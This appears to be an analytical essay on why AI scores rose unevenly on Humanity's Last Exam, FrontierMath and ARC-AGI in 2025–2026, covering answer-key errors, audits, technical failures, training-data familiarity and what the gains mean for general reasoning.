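Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly than the other tests both in percentage points and in ability units, which correct for the shape of the curve:

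| Test | Change in best score | Months | Points per month | Ability units per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 95.8% | 19 | 4.9 | 0.35 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1) | 6.3% to 38% | 8 | 3.9 | 0.27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 8.0% to 54.8% | 22 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 26.6% to 64.7% | 14 | 2.7 | 0.12 |

One possible reason is that some answers in the exam's answer key are wrong, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. According to the official leaderboard page, frontier models will eventually hit this "noise ceiling". In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition, so that researchers could switch to it when models reach the ceiling. But a ceiling explains only a small part of the difference. If no model could score above 70%, the best score without tools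 would have risen from 11% to 78% of that maximum, or 0.15 units a month, which is still much slower than on the other two tests.

Lack of interest from developers doesn't explain it either. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025. The four companies also published scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

A more likely reason is that the exam's questions have little in common. A model that gets better at combining rules can use that skill on most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but knowing more about hummingbird bones doesn't help with the medieval pronunciation of Hebrew. The exam's questions also vary in how hard they are for a given model, which makes its score rise more gradually as it improves. For example, if a model's ability rises from two units below the average question's difficulty to two units above it,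 its score goes from 12% to 88% when every question is equally hard. When half the questions are three units easier than average and half are three units harder, the same improvement raises its score only from 37% to 63%.

FrontierMath also requires a lot of knowledge, but only of mathematics. Epoch AI had asked the people who wrote its Tier 1–3 problems to rate how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one needed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), while the correlation with creativity was much weaker (−0.09). Epoch concluded that the model had improved mainly by knowing more mathematics and applying it more accurately. Developers can concentrate on mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, but they can't do the same for the dozens of fields in Humanity's Last Exam.

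Models also benefit from being able to check their answers as they work. ARC Prize argued in December 2025 that reasoning models could reliably handle a kind of task if they had enough knowledge of the subject and a way to verify their results. On a grid puzzle, a model can try its rule on the example pairs before it answers. On FrontierMath, it can often test a formula on small cases in Python. It has no comparable test for a half-remembered fact about bird anatomy, and thinking for longer may only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

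The same models scored about 8 to 14 points higher with tools than without them. Web search should help with missing facts, but the exam's makers had already limited that benefit by removing questions whose answers were easy to find online.

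## How much of the failure was error in the tests

Models failed some questions because the answer key was wrong, and others because their answers never reached the grader. Epoch AI eventually found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam have disputed 15% to 30% of the answers they checked. These errors noticeably lowered the scores of strong models but explain little of the single-digit scores of early 2025.

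### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Soon after the launch, mathematicians reviewed a random sample of problems for a second time, and Epoch reported that about one in 20 needed correction. It considered this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, reviewers in an early second review checked 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two with answers too easy to guess.

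Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, close to Epoch's early estimates. But if the ten faults were all in different problems, 29% of the problems in the sample were faulty. The early estimates may have been low partly because they left out the less obvious faults.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, and it promised new scores once people had checked them. The corrected edition, v2, followed on June 12 with even more changes than the notice had suggested:

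| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI had long distinguished three places where a problem can go wrong: the statement, which may be ambiguous, the stored answer, and the grader, which is the program that checks a model's answer. It had already corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty statement. Epoch also found a mistake in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but the stored answer was for the problem the author had meant to write.

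### How much the corrections raised scores

After the January repairs, Epoch regraded old answers to the problem with the faulty grader, which gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 one more correct answer each. For the problem with the faulty statement, it reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained two problems out of 48, or about four percentage points. The weaker models, which were not rerun, gained nothing from the new grader, and solving the other problem could have added at most about two percentage points to their scores.

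Epoch also tested a selection of older models on v2. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's collection of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore made models in general look weaker than they were, without much favoring any one company.

The effect of the corrections is harder to separate from real progress when the v1 and v2 scores come from different models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems on v1, or 38%. Two days after v2 came out, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the new Tier 4, which would be 36 of 41 problems.

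The corrections to 12 problems can explain only part of that 50-point difference. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions were all to problems without errors, and it would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, six problems behind Claude Fable 5.

A less generous assumption is that it would have solved the corrected problems as often as the sound ones. At least 29 of the private problems were sound, so it solved at most 62% of them (18 of 29). By that estimate, the corrections account for about half of the difference and better models for the rest. The corrections probably contributed less than that, because some of the 18 solved problems may have had faults that didn't prevent a correct answer from matching the key.

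Some websites list v1 and v2 scores together. A single-run score on the private Tier 4 problems often shows which version was used, because it must be a multiple of 1/48 on v1 and of 1/41 on v2. The v1 records of 19%, 31% and 38% correspond to 9, 15 and 18 problems out of 48, and no whole number of problems out of 41 rounds to any of them. But a score of 88% could be either 42 out of 48 or 36 out of 41, so the date is also needed to tell them apart.

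### The ceiling in Epoch's repeated runs

Eight months before the audit, Epoch AI tried to find out how many FrontierMath problems existing models could solve. Its article *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It counts a problem as solved if at least one run gets it right, a measure known as pass@$N$ for $N$ runs.

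Earlier work had suggested that pass@$N$ rises by the same amount each time $N$ doubles. If so, enough attempts would eventually solve the whole test. GPT-5's score rose more and more slowly instead:

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

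Each gain was about one point smaller than the last, so the author expected perhaps half a point from the next doubling and a ceiling below 50%. As a check, the author gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

These attempts couldn't rule out a small chance of success. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. It would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

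Adding all of Epoch's other runs, from several companies' models, brought the number of problems solved to 165 of 290, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had. The 32 GPT-5 runs contributed only one such problem, which suggests that the models had similar strengths.

The author estimated the overall ceiling by extrapolating from the slowing gains of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which together might add seven points. The author then added six points for all the other models, an admitted guess, and arrived at about 70%.

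The remaining 30% would include both faulty problems and problems that were too hard. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The author cautiously assumed 10%, which left 20% of the problems as too hard.

The later audit suggests that this assumption was much too low. Faulty problems may explain part of the ceiling, though this is an inference, not Epoch's own conclusion. A model may fail a problem in every run because it can't solve it or because the answer key is wrong. Models had never solved 125 of the 290 problems. If 43% of the private problems had errors, and half of those errors kept a correct answer from matching the key, models could get about 62 problems right only by luck, which is about half the number they never solved.

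The figure of one half is only an illustration, because the audit's totals don't include how many errors had that effect. If all of them did, the models of October 2025 would have solved nearly every sound problem in Tiers 1–3, which is hard to believe. Solve rates also fell from the easier tiers to the harder ones.

Tier 4 provides better evidence that difficulty mattered. It had a slightly lower share of errors than the other tiers, yet models had solved only nine of its 48 private problems by that October. Even if all 19 faulty problems were private and impossible to get right, models had never solved 20 of the 29 sound private problems.

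### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Readers of Humanity's Last Exam could earn rewards for reporting errors until March 21, 2025. Phan and colleagues removed the faulty questions and replaced some of them with others from a reserve.

In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human reviewers with AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The estimate covers only chemistry and biology, so it can't be applied to the whole exam, whose largest subject is mathematics.

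The news report attributed the problem partly to hurried checking. The experts who reviewed submissions spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to confirm that the answer was fully correct. Adversarial filtering may also have contributed, because it lets wrong answer keys through.

In their own check, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if it includes every answer that at least one expert disputed. The gap between the makers' estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore depend largely on how many experts have to object. The dissenting expert can also be mistaken, so a disputed answer is not necessarily wrong. The makers responded by announcing HLE-Rolling, the continually corrected edition of the exam.

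In *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam in two stages (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution, while several models made eight attempts at the question. Alibaba's own reviewers accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound. In the second stage, two expert teams separately proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose among them.

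The team accepted 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and left the other 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up nearly three-quarters of the exam, but that share doesn't measure how much of it was wrong. Many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The team also limited its repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions in other fields often stayed uncertain because nobody could settle them.

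Some of the errors were simple. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task was to say how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original key gave a rate below 1, because different computing routines can produce slightly different numbers, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. Another question described paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The correct location of the damage was the midbrain, but the key gave the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem.

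Most of the faulty reference answers were wrong rather than vague or incomplete. In biology and medicine, 97% of them were wrong.

### What happened when models took the repaired exam

Zhai and colleagues gave the same models the original and the corrected exam, using only the text questions and averaging five attempts at each. The last column covers only questions for which the team had changed the wording or the answer:

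| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain in points | Repaired questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 19% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 20% → 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 14% → 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 14% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 14% → 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 8% → 47% |
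| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 8% → 43% |

The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 points overall, so about 26% of the text questions had errors that affected scoring. The gains of most other models give nearly the same share.

Grok 4.1 Fast gained more than Gemini 3 Pro, despite starting with half the score. One might have expected the opposite, since stronger models have more correct answers to lose to errors. The 26% share implies that Gemini 3 Pro scored about 48% on the questions the team left alone, almost the same as on the repaired ones. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% on the questions left alone, far below its 43% on the repaired ones.

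So the repaired questions were easier than the rest for the weaker models. Some may have been ordinary questions that passed the filter only because the answer key was wrong. The repairs may also have favored answers that models tend to give, since models had helped to check the old answers and propose new ones. Experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence, but some bias could remain. The measured gains may therefore overstate the effect of errors, but errors probably remain among the 689 uncertain questions.

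Wrong answer keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because high-confidence correct answers were marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 points to 36 on the corrected exam, and Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 73 to 63. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 points to 28. The models were still overconfident, since the lowest calibration error on the whole corrected exam was 32 points.

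### Timeouts, server errors and token limits

Technical failures can also lower a score. In April 2025 ARC Prize tested o3 on its high setting, which lets the model reason for longest, and got answers to only 15 of the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 6% accuracy on those 15, or one puzzle. The smaller o4-mini answered 11 on the same setting and got 18% right, or two puzzles.

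o3's published score of about 3% came from the medium setting, so the missing answers did not cause it. ARC Prize left the incomplete runs off its leaderboard and warned that they probably overstated the models' ability, because models were most likely to solve the puzzles they finished quickly. On the old puzzles, o3 returned 37 of 100 answers on the high setting and got 82% of them right. When ARC Prize later completed the test, o3 scored 60.8% on the old puzzles and 6.5% on the new ones, so it did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 even without the timeouts.

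Epoch AI counted some technical failures as wrong answers, but the effect on scores was small. If a company's server still failed to respond after at least ten retries, Epoch marked Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro wrong on that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of 290 problems this way and scored 10%. It would have scored about 11% if it had solved those problems as often as the others. The same correction raises Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tier 4 from 19% to 20%. Correcting for Grok 4's interrupted attempts on Tier 4 raises its score from 2.1% to 2.5%.

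In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch's harness, so staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model set a record by solving 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. If Epoch had counted the timeouts as failures, it could have missed the record.

Token limits made a modest difference as well. Under the old limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 and ran out of tokens on 3% of the problems. With ten times as many tokens, it scored 29% and never ran out. Solving every problem on which it had previously run out would explain only three of the four points. The rest was probably luck, since the standard error of a 25% score on 290 problems is about 2.5 points. The higher limit was introduced after the launch scores but before the higher scores that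 followed.

### Why errors can't rescue a very low score

Suppose a share $e$ of a test's questions have keys that no correct answer can match. If a model would answer a share $p$ of properly keyed questions correctly, its score will be

$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,p$$

Dividing the score by $1-e$, where $e$ is the share of faulty questions, gives the model's success rate on sound questions. The table shows the result for three possible values of $e$. The highest is the share found in the FrontierMath audit, and using it means assuming, unrealistically, that every error blocked a correct answer.

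| Faulty questions | A score of 5% becomes | A score of 25% becomes | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 27.8% | 55.6% |
| 26% | 6.8% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| 42% | 8.6% | 43.1% | 86.2% |

Correcting for the highest share of faulty questions adds 36 points to a score of 50% but less than four to a score of 5%. Errors alone could have reduced a true success rate of 50% to a score of 5% only if 90% of the questions were faulty.

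The formula assumes that models do equally well on sound questions and repaired ones, which wasn't true of the weaker models on Humanity's Last Exam. A more generous calculation for o1, which scored 8.0% at launch, assumes it could have solved 43% of the repaired questions, as the much newer Grok 4.1 Fast did. That would raise its score by about 11 points, to 19%. Errors may therefore have hidden more than half of o1's correct answers, but it would still have missed four questions in five.

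o4-mini solved three of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems at launch. If all three were among the 29 problems that were certainly sound, its success rate on those was 10%, compared with 6% on the whole tier.

ARC-AGI-2 had the least room for errors of this kind. At least two people had solved each puzzle, so people could reach its stored answer. GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8%, so at most the equivalent of five puzzles could have had an unreachable answer. Removing five puzzles would have raised o3's score from 3.0% to 3.1%.

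The errors in Humanity's Last Exam matter much more for recent scores. The top official score in November 2026 was 54.8%. If 15.4% of the exam's official answers are wrong, as the makers' check suggests, that score would correspond to getting 65% of the sound questions right, or 74% if the share of wrong answers is 26%.

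## Whether the gains were general or specific to the tests

Even when a test's answer key has no errors, a higher score can't show whether a model has become better at reasoning in general or only at the kind of question on the test. In December 2025 the founders of ARC Prize, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, considered the year's gains real, but thought that models could reason well only about subjects their training had covered and that AGI still needed new ideas.

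ARC Prize's review of the year called reasoning models a "profound upgrade" and ranked them alongside the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in importance. It said such models could automate a task with "no new science needed" if they had enough knowledge of the subject and a way to check results. The founders found it strange that the models' reasoning depended on their knowledge, since people can reason about things they know little about, and wanted research into separating the two.

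### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can produce almost any amount of it on a given task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Chollet's definition therefore takes account of a system's priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience (what it has practiced on). Without the weights that Chollet attaches to each part, the measure is roughly

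$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has seen before. Suppose two programs each solve half of a set of new puzzles, one after practicing on 100 puzzles and the other after a million. They have the same skill, but the program that needed 100 is far more intelligent by this definition.

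The founders used the same distinction to explain why AI had not reached the contest's 85% target. They wrote that the accuracy gap was "now primarily bottlenecked by engineering," while the efficiency gap still needed science and new ideas. They were right that accuracy would rise quickly. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% about two months later, and four contest teams had passed that score by December 2026. Their view of efficiency is harder to judge, because it depends on whether efficiency is measured by money spent or by the amount of practice a system needs.

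### Did the models already know the puzzles?

ARC Prize gives a language model each grid as rows of digits. People see the same grids in color, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The model's instructions mention neither the colors nor ARC, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its working and correctly called 6 magenta. Even with the ten colors given, a random guess would match both digits to the right colors only once in 90 tries.

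The founders concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. That is very likely, since the public puzzles and their answers are online. But the color code doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or that Google had trained it on ARC deliberately. It also doesn't show how much the knowledge helped, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't help a solver find the rule of a new puzzle.

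A model that had never seen the hidden puzzles could still prepare well for them by practicing on the public ones, because ARC Prize had balanced the two sets. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this "knowledge overfitting" and asserts that it was happening on both versions of the test, by accident or by design. The founders believed it was raising scores but couldn't estimate by how much.

Practice on similar material can help. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, relied heavily on computer-generated training data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a post by an independent developer, attributes most of the commercial models' gains to such practice. Reasoning models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen steadily, while models without reasoning training still scored in single digits, and the developer inferred from this that companies were probably training on large numbers of synthetic ARC puzzles.

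The scores suggest that the gains came from training after the first, general stage, but they don't show what that training contained. Companies also train reasoning models on math and programming, and models that get better at checking and revising their work there could carry that over to the grids. To find out whether the gains came from this or from practice on ARC-like puzzles, someone would have to train the same model with and without such puzzles, and none of the companies has published that comparison.

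Comparing scores on public and hidden puzzles partly tests whether the gains were general. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq found many language models did much worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. Poetiq expected its own system's score on ARC-AGI-1 to fall for that reason. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq had reported more than 60% on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize then measured 54% on semi-private ones. Familiarity with the public puzzles may explain that drop, but it can't explain how the system solved more than half of the semi-private ones.

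### What each puzzle cost

ARC Prize began publishing costs with ARC-AGI-2 because it did not want to reward exhaustive search, which could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited resources. ARC Prize chose money as its first measure of efficiency because it was the easiest to compare between people and machines. These are the figures for ARC-AGI-2:

| Solver | Reported | Score | Cost per puzzle |
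|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | March 2025 | 60% | $17 |
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | March 2025 | About 4% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3, high setting | June 2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| NVARC, contest winner | December 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
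| Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% (public puzzles) | Under $8 |
| Fields Model, contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | At most about $0.42 |

The human figure is mostly the price of getting people to show up, and ARC Prize thought that people could do the work for $2 to $5 per puzzle. The $200 for the o3 preview is also doubtful, because ARC Prize later repriced the same setting at $26 on the old puzzles. (The last figure in the table is a ceiling, from the contest's limit of $50 for 120 puzzles.)

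When the founders wrote their review, no system matched a person on both accuracy and cost. Claude Opus 4.5 cost less than a person but solved far fewer puzzles, while Poetiq's system came close to human accuracy but cost nearly twice as much as a person. Later that month, Poetiq reported 75% for under $8. A year later, the contest winner solved far more puzzles than Poetiq's first system, at less than a seventieth of the cost.

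The efficiency gap, measured in dollars per puzzle, closed within a year. This doesn't refute the founders, because the price per puzzle leaves out what the developer spent on training beforehand. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* objects to ARC Prize's own chart on the grounds that a company can, with enough advance training, make the test puzzles familiar to its model, which then solves them cheaply. Chollet's definition counts that training as experience, so a system can be cheap to run and still be an inefficient learner.

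Counting the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game comes closer to measuring how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in the next version of the test. This count still leaves out the model's training, so nobody has yet compared people and leading models on the full definition.

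### How a refinement loop works

Poetiq's system has a language model write a program for each puzzle and then uses the puzzle's own examples to find mistakes:

1. The model studies the example pairs and writes a program that should turn the first grid of each pair into the second.
2. The system runs the program and checks its output.
3. If the output is wrong, the model gets the errors back and revises the program.
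4. The system repeats this in several independent runs and combines their answers.

The check works without the hidden answer because each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. But a program can reproduce all the examples and still use the wrong rule.

With this loop around it, Gemini 3 Pro went from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. That is about 38 times the cost. If the extra money had bought 38 independent attempts, each with a 31% chance of success on any puzzle, and the system could always recognize a right answer, it would have solved nearly everything:

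$$1-(1-0.31)^{38}>99.99\%$$

With the loop, Gemini still missed 46% of the puzzles. Many of them must have been beyond the model no matter how often it tried, or else the loop accepted wrong programs. The loop made Gemini more reliable on puzzles it had some chance of solving, but couldn't supply every idea the model lacked.

Reasoning models do something similar on their own. ARC Prize quotes reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 that identifies a proposed answer as breaking one of the puzzle's requirements and says to re-examine it. Such checking can waste tokens. On one of the old puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

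Poetiq built its solver for ARC puzzles, and a critic quoted by The Decoder doubted that the approach would transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. The company also reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle, so the solver didn't depend on one company's model.

The method applies wherever a program can check an answer, including much of coding and mathematics. ARC Prize said these loops were usually built for one subject at a time, and it expected more general versions to become part of commercial models. Building one for a legal argument or a business plan would be much harder, because no set of solved examples shows whether the answer is right.

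### Small networks with little training

Several tiny networks did surprisingly well on the puzzles without being trained on any text. The smallest, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Liao and Gu (2025) built it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* to test whether compressing information is enough to produce intelligent behavior. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and searches for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

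| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Transformer from *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* | Not stated | 44% | 7% |

These scores come from a mix of public and semi-private puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The parameter counts can also be misleading. The developer of the 67-cent transformer says the Tiny Recursive Model's count of 7 million excludes more than 100 million parameters in a table that stores information about individual puzzles.

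ARC Prize tested which parts of one of these systems, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from the Singapore company Sapient, accounted for its performance. The model has a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module directs a fast working one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of it. A refinement loop mattered much more than this design. Letting the network revise its answer just once during training raised its score by 13 points.

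Most of the model's skill was also specific to the puzzles it was tested on. Sapient had trained it on 560 other puzzles and on the solved examples from 400 test puzzles, but not on the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from training, the score on public puzzles fell only from 41% to 31%. The network identified each puzzle by a number, so it couldn't attempt one that was missing from its training.

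A network that can only solve ARC puzzles outscored GPT-4.5, which had scored 10.3% on the old set. This supports the skeptics' suspicion that a good score needn't indicate general intelligence. But it also weakens their argument from low scores, because if a narrow network can beat a broadly capable model, failing the puzzles is poor evidence of how capable a model is elsewhere.

The small networks also show that companies didn't necessarily need vast numbers of practice puzzles to raise their scores. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as images and trained a network only on ARC data. It scored 60.4% on the old puzzles, close to the average person's 64%. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's contest winner had scored 24%.

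By Chollet's definition, these systems may be fairly intelligent within their narrow range, because they learn from little data and start with little knowledge. Large language models, by contrast, have enormous experience and a very wide range of skills. Neither kind of system combines that range with a person's ability to learn from a few examples, which is what the founders meant by the missing ideas.

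### Problems that OpenAI had not seen

FrontierMath allows a more direct test of whether a developer's access to questions raises its scores, because OpenAI never received some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups in March 2026:

| Tier | Problems and solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 (solutions only) |
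| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 (problems and solutions) |

The model did better on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not hold, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on the solutions it held. But the gap doesn't prove that access was useless. If the 18 problems the model solved had been distributed randomly among all 48, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Epoch did not consider the difference statistically significant in either tier.

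The results for Tiers 1–3 give more reason to suspect that access to the solutions helped. The model scored 10 percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 25 points. That is consistent with a moderate advantage from access or with none. But the held-out score is more useful. The model solved 42% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, while no model had solved more than 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch announced it.

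Google improved as well without any such access, and its Gemini 3 Pro tripled the first record on Tier 4.

These comparisons are good evidence against the simplest kind of cheating, memorizing the answers. They don't rule out training on other problems of the same type, which would raise scores on both groups equally. ARC Prize's hidden puzzles have the same weakness. A company that paid mathematicians to write thousands of similar problems would probably get a better score on FrontierMath, and its model would have learned some real mathematics. Whether that counts as a general gain depends on how much the skill helps with other kinds of problems.

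### Do the gains refute Marcus?

Gary Marcus had argued that making language models larger would not lead to AGI. Whether the gains of 2025 and 2026 count against this depends on what one means by scaling. A company can spend additional computing power in three ways:

- It can train a larger model on more text, which researchers call pretraining.
- It can train the model further on problems with checkable answers, so that it learns to reason at length.
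- It can let the finished model work longer on each question.

If "pure scaling" means only more pretraining, the scores mostly support Marcus. *ARC-AGI-2* recounts that years of enlarging language models barely raised scores on the old puzzles, and that scores jumped only with o3's reasoning. Extra computing at test time did little by comparison. In ARC Prize's results for the o3 preview, taking about 170 times as many samples per puzzle added only 12 points.

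Pretraining may still have mattered, since refinement loops work only if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the subject. The companies haven't published comparisons of how much each kind of spending contributed.

If scaling includes reasoning training and longer work on each question, Marcus's position looks much weaker. He had called reasoning models a rescue attempt, and the attempt succeeded on ARC-AGI-2, where the leading system was either a reasoning model or built on one throughout the rise in scores. This doesn't prove that computing power alone was enough, because companies surely improved their methods as well as spending more.

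Marcus would probably reply that the successful systems were no longer plain neural networks. In Poetiq's loop, a language model writes explicit programs and a computer runs them, which resembles the neurosymbolic AI Marcus has long recommended. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) adds some support. Their program, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's neural network from the previous year, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

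That reply works well for Poetiq and for Case and Danger's hybrid, but less well for ordinary reasoning models, which write out their working in words. One could count that working as symbolic, and ARC Prize compares it to a program in natural language. By that standard, though, GPT-5 was already neurosymbolic in August 2025, when Marcus cited it as evidence that the field was stuck.

Marcus could also return to his narrower point that reasoning training helps mainly where answers are easy to verify. That is true of the grid puzzles and FrontierMath. It is less true of Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose more slowly. But they still rose from 8% to about 55% without tools, so the gains were not confined to puzzles and mathematics.

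## Whether the gains carried over to a new kind of test and to research

If the gains of 2025 were general rather than specific to puzzles and exams, models might score low on an unfamiliar kind of test at first, but they should soon improve instead of continuing to fail. The same models should also make progress in real work. On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize launched an unfamiliar test called ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions.

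### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in as many as 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

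The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder and gave them different rules because it believed practice on similar puzzles had raised scores on its older tests. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level. Half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

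The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a model takes $a$ actions to finish a level and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the baseline, mainly to save money, since finishing at that pace would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

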